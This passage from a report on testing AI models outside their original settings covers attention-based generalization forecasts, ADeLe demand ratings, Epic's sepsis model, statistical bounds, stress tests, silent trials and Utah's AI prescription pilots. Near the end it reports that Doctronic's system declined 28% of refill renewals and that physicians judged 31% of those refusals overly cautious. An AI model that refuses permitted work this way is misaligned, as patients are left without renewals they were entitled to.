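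The heads could also predict a rule without helping the model follow it. When the researchers flattened the attention so that no head could track brackets, some models followed the nesting rule more closely, so the heads had been hindering them. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on source strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on new strings. An engineer who disables part of a model and sees no change on familiar data therefore has little reason to conclude that the part will not matter on other data.

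The first version of Li and colleagues' study, released in July 2025, covered only brackets. A later revision added 79 somewhat larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb starts its question with "Doesn't". A model's attention on familiar sentences predicted which rule it would follow, with an AUC of 0.76. This task is also artificial, with a vocabulary of 71 items and two known rules.

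Li and colleagues needed many models whose behavior on the new data they could check in order to find out which attention patterns were informative. A hospital has one model and no short list of rules the model might have learned. Li and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and expect the analysis to be harder in larger models. They also cite two encouraging studies of language models. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that internal features with a causal role on familiar data predicted errors under a shift better than features without one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied how a model counts and used its attention patterns to design an input that made it fail.

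### Matching a model's abilities to a question's demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) explain a model's successes and failures without looking inside it. Their method, ADeLe, uses 18 rubrics to rate what a question demands. Eleven cover thinking skills such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

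A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against people's. They ran 15 models on the questions. For each skill, they plotted a model's success rate against the demand level, counting only questions whose demands on other skills were no higher. A model's ability in a skill is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, and its 18 abilities form its profile.

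Zhou and colleagues illustrate a prediction with four abilities. The skill names below, for a question about calculating a drug dose, are added here to make the illustration concrete.

| Skill | Model's ability | Question's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding other minds | 1 | 0 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Medical knowledge | 4 | 1 |
| Attention | 2 | 0 |

The explanation predicts that the model will fail, because the question demands more quantitative reasoning (4) than the model has (2). With the simple formula from item response theory, the chance of success on that skill is 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 2)), or about 12%. An easier calculation, with a demand of 1, would raise it to 73%. The explanation therefore also suggests a remedy that a buyer can test, such as giving the model a calculator.

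Comparing the two profiles is easier to understand, but the published results come from a more flexible predictor. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that vote, on the 18 ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two "black-box" predictors that used the question's text without any ratings. One was a Llama model fine-tuned for the task, and the other used averaged word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words). The table gives the average AUC for predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly, weighted towards the more accurate models.

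| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from new tasks | Questions from new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model's on familiar tasks, but their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, the chances of success estimated from the ratings differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Once the ratings existed, training the random forest for one model took four seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a specialized chip.

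The forecasts were less reliable for the stronger reasoning models. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues think one cause is that the benchmarks contained too few questions hard enough for o1.

Microsoft's article *ADeLe*, about the version of the method published in Nature in April 2026, reports an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The ADeLe Team gives AUCs of 0.85 and 0.84 for these models on new tasks. The 88% figure resembles their AUCs on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87, but an AUC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

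### What ADeLe's tests leave out

The "new" benchmarks were among the same 20, and all of them were written questions that a program could grade. A hospital's notes may have abbreviations, gaps and mistakes that no benchmark question has. The tests also included no long tasks with tools and no users who change the course of a conversation. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version.

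Neither black-box predictor was a leading language model that had read examples of the target model's work, the baseline that no tool could beat in CHIVE. The supplement to the Nature version lists comparisons with other rating schemes, including a single rating of general difficulty. The single rating is a useful check on whether 18 scales are necessary, but it doesn't replace a comparison with a strong language model that uses no scales.

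A hospital could try ADeLe on its own triage notes before it has any diagnoses, because the ratings require only the text. Like the other methods of forecasting performance from unlabelled cases, it would miss a change in the hospital's definition of "urgent". A sensible use would be to find the notes whose demands exceed the model's abilities and have doctors check those first.

### Whether explanations help people notice failures

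Someone who can predict a model's outputs may still overlook its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants could see how the model calculated a price, and others saw only the result. When the model was simple, seeing the calculation helped people predict its outputs. But people who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments, such as a one-bedroom with three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them.

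In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems. Without AI help, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. They then saw predictions from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heat maps showed that the model relied on irrelevant features, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

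In a third experiment, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) compared familiar and unfamiliar cases directly (*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*). They let people explore how a model's prediction would change if the inputs were different. Participants found the model's help more useful when they could do this, but their decisions improved little, and the researchers warn that this kind of exploration may reinforce people's biases.

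These studies used classifiers and simple formulas, so explanations might help people more when they come from a language model that can answer their questions. But a hospital should not assume that nurses will catch more of a triage model's mistakes just because the model displays its reasons.

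## Testing in several other domains

A hospital that wants to know whether a model works outside the place where its developers built it can look for results from other places that have tried it. *External validation* means scoring a finished model, unchanged, on data from a place or period that played no part in building it. This measures how well the model works in the place tested, so nobody has to predict that from the original test set. A buyer somewhere else still has to extrapolate, but from better evidence than a test-set score.

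### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in June 2021, using data from 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. When set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of them (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

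The change of hospital may explain only part of the gap. The researchers also used a definition of sepsis closer to Medicare's and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Timing had a large effect in a later Michigan study of 77,000 adults. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when scores from the whole stay were counted. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* adds that this fell to 62% with data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The Michigan researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicions. Such inputs are a shortcut like the chest drain, because they are most informative once staff already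 suspect the disease.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the new version did better than the old one at all four health systems studied. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

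### Planning the test and reporting it

Before seeing any results, an evaluator should freeze the model version, the software that prepares its inputs, the alert cutoff, the definition of the outcome and the rules for excluding patients. If the evaluator adjusts any of these to suit the results, data from the new site have influenced the model or its score, and the test is no longer fully external.

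These choices can change a result considerably. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 against three established definitions of sepsis, using 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour when a patient had no blood count yet, which excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. At Emory Healthcare, the AUC was 0.90 when each visit counted once and 0.76 when every prediction during the stay counted separately.

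Test results also depend on which sites are chosen. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the original model at nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. A vendor that tested such a model only at small community hospitals could report accurate results that would mislead a cancer center. An evaluator should therefore include sites with different patients and equipment, at least one site where the model is likely to struggle, and one that resembles the buyer's. A buyer can also ask the vendor for a list of every site where it ran the model, including any not in its brochure.

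A report on each site should give the model's *discrimination* (how well it ranks patients, measured by the AUC) and its *calibration* (how closely the predicted risks match what happens). Staff also need to know how many cases the model misses and how many false alarms it raises at the cutoff they will use.

The report should also show the score for the worst subgroup, since an average can hide a weak result for the patients who matter most. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases. About two-thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Ranking them below the seriously ill raises the overall AUC but is of little help to a nurse on a ward.

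A bad result for a small subgroup may be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in every group, the worst of 20 groups of 100 patients will score about 84% on average. The evaluator should test the model on new patients from the worst group before concluding that it fails there.

### When the ranking survives but the cutoff fails

If a second hospital's equipment halved every score a model gave, the model could rank patients as well there as at the first hospital and still be useless there.

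| Patients | Scores at the first hospital | Scores at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Four with sepsis | 90, 80, 70, 40 | 45, 40, 35, 20 |
| Four without sepsis | 60, 30, 20, 10 | 30, 15, 10, 5 |

At both hospitals, 15 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.94. With an alert cutoff of 50, the first hospital catches three of its four cases and has one false alarm. The second gets no alerts. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, point out that the AUC stays the same whenever the scores change but their order does not. They recommend applying the same cutoff to both datasets and reporting how much the rates of caught cases and false alarms change. They also want developers to check whether a small change in the cutoff would change those rates a lot.

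Wong and colleagues worked out which score would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of their four health systems.

| Health system | AUC | Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | False alarms among patients without sepsis | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
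| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. All four systems had tuned the model on their own patients, so the table compares four related models and can't show how well a single unchanged model would perform across systems. It does show that the scores were not on a common scale even after local tuning. MetroHealth has the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than in Oregon because only 1.8% of its patients had sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

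A change in how common a disease is can also spoil calibration without affecting the AUC. Suppose 10% of patients at the first hospital have the disease and 5% at the second, with no other change than this label shift. A patient with a correct risk of 20% at the first hospital has odds of 0.25. At the second, the same patient's odds are 0.25 × (5/95) / (10/90) = 0.118, which is a risk of about 11%. A doctor there who trusted the original risk estimates would treat too many people.

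### Why one outside dataset is not enough

External validations of the first Epic model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that had read only one of them could have judged the model poor or good, depending on which one it read.

The ranking of rival models can also vary from site to site. In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, Hanson and Jha (2026) trained 11 image models to classify pictures from a camera the patient swallows. They used pictures from a Norwegian hospital for training, then tested the models on videos from other Norwegian patients and on pictures from Germany and Delhi. The table gives the ranks of three of the models.

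| Model | Norway | Germany | Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| FocalNet-Base | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Across all 11 models, the Norwegian ranking correlated at 0.70 with the German one but only at 0.19 with the Delhi one. The German and Delhi rankings correlated at 0.26. Someone who had checked only the German pictures would have concluded that the Norwegian ranking holds up in new settings. One possible reason for the difference is that some of the German pictures came from the same type of capsule as the Norwegian ones.

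With only 11 models, these correlations are very uncertain. The rough 95% ranges are 0.2 to 0.9 for Germany and −0.5 to 0.7 for Delhi, so the difference could be due to chance. Even between the two halves of the Norwegian data, the correlation was only 0.57. The evidence that performance itself fell is better. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each type of finding equal weight, Swin-B averaged 0.31 in Norway and 0.19 in Delhi, while changing the random seed typically moved a score by about 0.01.

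### Taking turns as the outside hospital

In *leave-one-domain-out* testing, a developer with data from several hospitals trains a model on all but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test set. This gives one outside test per hospital. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, did this with 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals. Their models predicted who would die within 30 days of receiving a new heart valve through a catheter. They used only the training hospitals' data to work out how to fill in missing values, so that information from the test hospital would not leak into training.

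Each round produces a different model, so the method tests how the developer builds models rather than any single model. If the developer then trains a final model on all five hospitals, there is no unused hospital left to test it on.

A model's overall score at a hospital also depends on both how well it predicts for familiar kinds of patient and how many unfamiliar ones the hospital has. To separate these effects, Azizmalayeri and colleagues used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It does this worse for records unlike those it was trained on, so the reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar a patient is. They sorted each outside hospital's patients into ten equal groups, from most to least familiar, and plotted the model's prediction error for each group.

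Prediction error tended to rise as patients became less familiar, whichever hospital was the external test site. At Hospital 4 it rose gradually, then jumped for the least familiar tenth of patients. The model did reasonably well for most patients there, although an ordinary external validation would have suggested that it did not transfer to that hospital. A hospital with few unfamiliar patients could use such a model and withhold predictions for those patients, but a hospital with many would need to adapt the model first.

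The researchers also reweighted each outside hospital's patients to resemble those in the training data. This shrank or removed the gap between inside and outside performance for Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, but a clear gap remained at Hospital 5. Fewer patients died there (2.7%, against 3.4% at the others), and reweighting hardly changed that rate. Patients with the same measurements may have had a different risk of death at Hospital 5 (a concept shift).

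Part of the rise in error may be unavoidable. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Even perfect predictions score 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029 for patients with a 3% risk of death and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for patients with a 10% risk. If unfamiliar patients are sicker, a perfect model will seem to do worse on them. The AUC also differed between familiar and unfamiliar patients, which suggests that higher risk isn't the whole explanation. The method is also practical because the developer can send the autoencoder to an outside hospital without sending any patient records.

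### How much several domains prove

Suppose a vendor has tested a frozen triage model at nine hospitals, and the worst of them missed 6% of urgent patients. A tenth hospital wants to know how likely it is to do worse than that. If nothing known in advance sets it apart from the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the worst result. The tenth hospital therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of being the worst, or slightly less if ties are possible. For *n* tested domains,

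probability that a new domain's error exceeds the worst of the *n* is at most 1 / (*n* + 1).

Statisticians call the domains *exchangeable* if every order of them is equally likely. Under that assumption, after testing in nine domains, there is a 10% chance that the model will do worse in a new domain than in any of the nine. The chance falls to 5% with 19 tested domains and to 1% with 99.

The formula does not include the number of patients, so even with a million patients from four hospitals, there is still a 20% chance that a new hospital does worse than all four. Larger samples make each hospital's result more precise, but measuring how much hospitals differ requires more hospitals. The rule also does not limit how bad the new result could be, and it holds only if the vendor reports every site. If the vendor tests nine hospitals and drops the worst result, the chance that a new hospital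 does worse than the worst one reported doubles from 10% to 20%.

### Forecast intervals and the lottery experiment

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to the whole process of training a model in one domain and using it in another. Its data come from 44 groups of people in 14 papers. Participants named the sure amount of money they valued as much as a given lottery, such as a 50% chance of winning $10.

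The researchers trained a model on one group, measured its error on another, and did this for all 1,892 ordered pairs. The middle 90% of those errors gives a forecast interval for the error on a new group. Because none of the measured errors involve the new group, the guarantee is weaker than 90%. Of all the ordered pairs that 45 groups can form, 43/45 leave out any given group, so the interval covers the new error with a probability of at least

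0.90 × 43/45 = 86%.

"The Transfer Performance of Economic Models" compared economic theories of how people value risk with two general-purpose learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression. When the training and test data came from the same group of participants, the general-purpose methods had lower errors than the two main economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small: the error of the best economic model, a version of prospect theory, averaged 1.06 times that of the random forest. When the models were tested on a different group from the one they were trained on, the upper ends of the forecast intervals for error were about twice as high for the general-purpose methods as for the economic models. The intervals overlapped, so the economic models would not always have lower errors, but they were much less likely to have very large ones.

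The general-purpose methods seem to have had more trouble with new lotteries than with new groups of people. Andrews and colleagues tested this with data from 30 countries where people had priced nearly the same set of lotteries. If the general-purpose methods had learned quirks of the group they trained on, they should have done badly there too, but all the models had nearly identical intervals for their errors. When the researchers instead trained on one lottery and tested on others, the economic models' advantage was even larger than in the main experiment.

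A simplified version of their example shows why. A person values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained on that answer alone predicts $3 for every lottery. An expected-utility model, which assumes each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before, also fits that answer. A new lottery pays $20 10% of the time and $10 otherwise, and the person values it at $11. The tree still predicts $3, while the expected-utility model predicts just under $11.

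This result supports the argument that knowing a mechanism helps people extrapolate, at least when the inputs are new and the theory is roughly right. It is weaker evidence about large neural networks, which the experiment did not include. The gap between the two kinds of model also narrowed when the researchers trained them on three groups instead of one.

### When the domains are not exchangeable

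The 1/(*n* + 1) rule does not apply if the buyer already knows that its site differs from the test sites in a relevant way. A cancer center, for example, can't treat itself as a random addition to a list of community hospitals. If four of a vendor's 19 test sites are cancer centers, the buyer could apply the rule to those four alone, but that leaves a 20% chance that its result will be worse than all four. The rule also fails if performance changes steadily over time, because next year's hospitals then differ predictably from last year's.

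Hospitals that agree to test new software may have better records or more staff than those that don't. Andrews and colleagues cite a similar problem in a series of energy-conservation experiments, where the first sites had features associated with larger effects.

They also give a weaker guarantee for domains that are only roughly comparable. Suppose that each kind of hospital may be up to *g* times more or less common among future users than among the tested sites. For a frozen model tested at *n* hospitals, their bound implies that the probability of a new hospital doing worse than the worst tested one is at most *g*² / (*n* + *g*²). With *g* = 1, this is the original rule. With *g* = 2, the upper limit is 31% after testing nine hospitals, 17% after 19, and 5% after 76. The test results can't be used to determine *g*, and the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of hospital that had no chance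 of being tested, however many others are tested.

### Deliberate stress tests

An evaluator who can't test a model at 19 hospitals can still create difficult conditions, for example by holding back the most extreme cases in an existing dataset. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this in *ControlledShifts* with about 45,000 driving scenes and five models that predict where road users will go next. They trained the models on ordinary scenes and tested them on scenes that were extreme in one respect. The table gives the average change in error from scenes like those in training to the held-out ones.

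| Held-out scenes | Error in final position | Predicted paths that hit another road user |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +1% | 0% |
| Most irrelevant road users, with those users then removed | +21% | −22% |
| Most safety-critical | +11% | +26% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13% | −5% |

The models would have appeared to have no problem on the random selection. Of the three stress tests, the safety-critical scenes caused the smallest rise in position error but the only rise in predicted collisions, so a tester who measured only position error would have underestimated the danger. Some of the increase may have occurred because the scenes were harder, not because they were unfamiliar.

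The size of the drop can also be misleading. On the safety-critical scenes, the performance of a simple model that ignored the map and other traffic fell by only 3%, while AutoBot's fell by 21%. But AutoBot was still more accurate, with an error of 3.3 meters compared with 11.3 for the simple model. A stress test should therefore report both the final performance and the change.

An evaluator can also search for the cases on which a model does worst, using an approach similar to OODSelect's, and then test whether the weakness also appears in new cases of the same kind.

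For language models, a common stress test is to reword the question without changing the correct answer. In two 2026 studies described earlier, Karvonen and colleagues nearly eliminated one of Gemma's mistakes by renaming a program's parameters, and Raman and colleagues found lower accuracy when patients wrote the messages instead of doctors. Patients also leave things out, so their messages differed in information as well as wording.

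In a rewording test, the evaluator should count changes in both directions. If rewording 400 questions turns 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, but 10% of the results have changed. Language models can answer differently even when the wording stays the same, so the evaluator should also run the original questions twice and compare how often results change with and without rewording.

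Passing a mild stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass a slightly harder one. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained models to read handwritten digits using clean images and images with a little random noise, then tested the models at ten increasing levels of noise. For each training method, the table shows the average accuracy of the three models that did best at level 4.

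| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, standard training | 78% | 48% | 27% |
| Small network, mixup | 93% | 84% | 69% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 97% | 84% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, mixup | 85% | 49% | 27% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 98% | 92% | 77% |

Mixup and spectral decoupling are training methods that can make networks more robust. The ResNet-50 trained the standard way and the one trained with spectral decoupling were almost tied at level 4 but 22 points apart at level 6. Mixup helped the small network and hurt the large one, so a method that helps one network may not help another. Li and colleagues think that some networks relied on small details of the digits, which stay readable up to a point and then disappear in the noise. They found a similar pattern in color pictures altered to look as if they were taken in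 poor light.

These experiments used small networks and simple pictures, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current models. A hospital should still test its model at several strengths of alteration, including some beyond what it expects. If its oldest X-ray machine makes images 20% darker, it could test the model on images that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% darker. A model that does well at 20% but fails at 30% could stop working if the machine's images get slightly darker. The test should also include the mildest setting, because Li and colleagues found that training on heavily altered images sometimes made a network worse on lightly altered ones.

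## Trying the system where it will be used

Even with stress tests and results from other hospitals, a hospital buying a model still has to guess how much its own site differs from theirs. It can guess less by running the model on its own cases. The cheapest way is to label a sample of past cases and score the model on them. A *silent trial* costs more. The model runs on live cases and software records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. In a *staged release*, people do act on the outputs, and reviewers check fewer of them as good results build up. A *randomized trial* usually costs the most. The hospital randomly assigns who gets the model's help, so it can compare what happens with and without it.

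Raman and colleagues recommend a similar order for medical language models, starting with a benchmark and then testing assumptions one at a time. They point out that testing an assumption takes fewer cases than running a benchmark.

### A labelled local sample

Suppose a hospital picks 250 of last month's X-rays at random, has two radiologists diagnose them, and finds that the model is right about 200. The estimated accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of

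√(0.8 × 0.2 / 250) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 5 points.

The vendor may have tested the model on a million images, but if domain shift changes accuracy by 6 points, the vendor's score will still be 6 points off for this hospital. The local sample is typically off by 2.5 points, so it is the better guide whenever the shift changes accuracy by more than that. If the model's local accuracy is 80%, a local sample of 0.16 / *b*² cases is as accurate as a huge outside test, where *b* is the change in accuracy due to the shift, written as a fraction.

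| Effect of the shift on accuracy | Local cases with the same typical error as the outside score |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,600 |
| 2.5 points | 256 |
| 5 points | 64 |
| 10 points | 16 |

Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the re-collected ImageNet test set. Testing a model on about 20 of the new pictures would have predicted its accuracy on the rest as well as its score on the original test set did.

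A small sample gives much weaker evidence about uncommon cases. If 5% of emergency arrivals are urgent, 250 random arrivals include about 12 urgent patients. A model that catches all 12 could still have a true miss rate as high as 22%. The hospital can add more urgent patients from its records, but it should score them separately so they don't distort the overall figure.

The most common mistake is to test only on cases that already have a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose a model catches 90% of large collapsed lungs and 50% of small ones, and the two are equally common. It catches 70% overall. If the archive has a confirmed diagnosis for every large one but only a fifth of the small ones, the model will appear to catch 83%. Testing on a random sample of all X-rays avoids this, but someone has to diagnose the ones that nobody followed up. If the hospital also uses the sample to choose an alert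 cutoff, it needs new cases to test that cutoff.

### What a clean record proves

If a hospital sees no serious failures in a sample of *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*. For 300 cases, the limit is about 1%. This is the same calculation that required 149 urgent patients without a miss to show a miss rate below 2%.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
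|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Suppose a triage model makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 patients. A trial with 300 patients has a 3% chance of including such a mistake. A hospital group that used the model on 50,000 patients a year would see about five a year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the group would need about 30,000 patients without a fatal mistake, or about 47,000 if there was one.

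The formula also assumes that failures are independent, and software failures often aren't. If a broken data feed reports a normal temperature for every patient, the model may miss every infection that day, and 300 cases without a failure last month don't show how often the feed breaks. Engineers can uncover severe faults by deliberately testing the system on dangerous cases, but this doesn't measure how often those faults will occur in ordinary use.

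### Silent trials

Old records are more complete than live ones. By the time a hospital exports last month's data, late laboratory results have arrived and doctors have added the diagnosis to their notes. A model tested on those records may be using information that did not exist when it would have had to make its prediction. In a silent trial, the software stores each output with the time, so the hospital can check how early the model was right. A hospital could have used that check to learn, before any nurse saw an alert, how much worse Epic's sepsis model performed when patients had not yet met the criteria for sepsis.

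A silent trial also shows how much work a model would create for staff. Suppose an emergency department has 100 arrivals a day, five of them urgent, and the model flags four of the five along with 10% of the others. That is 13 or 14 alerts a day, about 30% of them correct. A head nurse can judge whether the staff could handle that many. The trial also shows how often the model receives incomplete data or produces its output too late to be useful.

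Outcomes are easier to interpret while nobody acts on the model's output. Grote and colleagues use the term *performativity* for a shift caused by using the model. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert with early antibiotics, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and a correct alert then looks like a false alarm. This can't happen while the alerts are hidden from staff.

For the same reason, a silent trial cannot show what nurses would do with the alerts. It also works best for systems whose output can be checked without anyone acting on it. An X-ray classifier gives one answer per image, and a coding agent can write a change that engineers compare with their own without merging it. A silent trial works less well for systems that depend on people's responses. A patient's second message to a chatbot depends on the first reply, which the patient never sees in a silent trial,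 and an agent that negotiates with suppliers cannot get past its first message.

Silent trials go wrong when staff see the outputs, or when the vendor updates the model during the trial and the results mix two versions. The hospital has to decide beforehand what to do if the model flags a patient in danger whom the staff have missed. Warning the staff is the obvious choice, but the hospital should record every warning, because those cases no longer show what would have happened without the model.

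### Utah's prescription pilots

In 2026, Utah allowed a few companies to try AI systems that renew or issue prescriptions. One of them, Nolla Health, treats acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), its system can prescribe only topical treatments, and only to adults whose acne is not severe. It uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from treatments approved in advance.

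A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then issues prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day, up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the middle stage as "covering 500 patients", which may mean that it ends at the 600th. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

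If physicians object to none of the first 100 prescriptions, the upper limit on the rate of objectionable ones is 3%. After 500 without an objection, it is 0.6%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 patients a year could still issue 60 objectionable prescriptions. But some objections are likely. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases. If physicians disagreed with 4%, the chance of no objections in 100 cases would be under 2%, and about 20 objections would be normal in 500. The state therefore has to decide how many objections it will tolerate, and of what kind.

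The Utah Department of Commerce has published numbers for another pilot, in which the company Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the system passes only if they agree with more than 98% of its decisions. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and for these they must agree with more than 99%. If the cases are independent, a system's chances of passing are as follows.

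| True rate of agreement | Passes the first stage (at most 4 disagreements in 250) | Passes the second stage (at most 9 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | almost 0% |
| 98% | 44% | under 1% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The second stage is much better at screening out weak systems, but during it patients get their drugs before a physician reviews the case. A system with 98% agreement has a 44% chance of reaching that stage, where physicians would disagree with about 20 of its 1,000 decisions. The state could fix this by making the first stage longer, but that would take more of physicians' time.

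A third company, Doctronic, has published early results from its pilot, which covers renewals of 191 common drugs. Before the pilot, the company said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. The two figures measure performance on different tasks, which is a good reason not to use the first to forecast the second.

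Doctronic also reports that either the first physician or a second one found 97% of renewals appropriate. The second physician reviewed cases where the first had withheld approval. Nobody seems to have rechecked the approved ones, so the second review could only raise the figure above 91%. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

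The system declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. One of the company's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might well help patients, but the first five months of results would be from an older version, and the change would affect the cases that version had passed to a physician.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That is a good answer about the safety of the first phase, but it doesn't address the later phases, which depend on what the first phase can detect.

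The American College of Physicians (ACP) raised a difficulty with this in a letter to the board's chair. A refill request can be an opportunity to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse or that a drug is causing problems. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might not learn of it either, and the two would agree. Following up some patients a few months later would test for such omissions, and so would having a physician interview a random sample from scratch.

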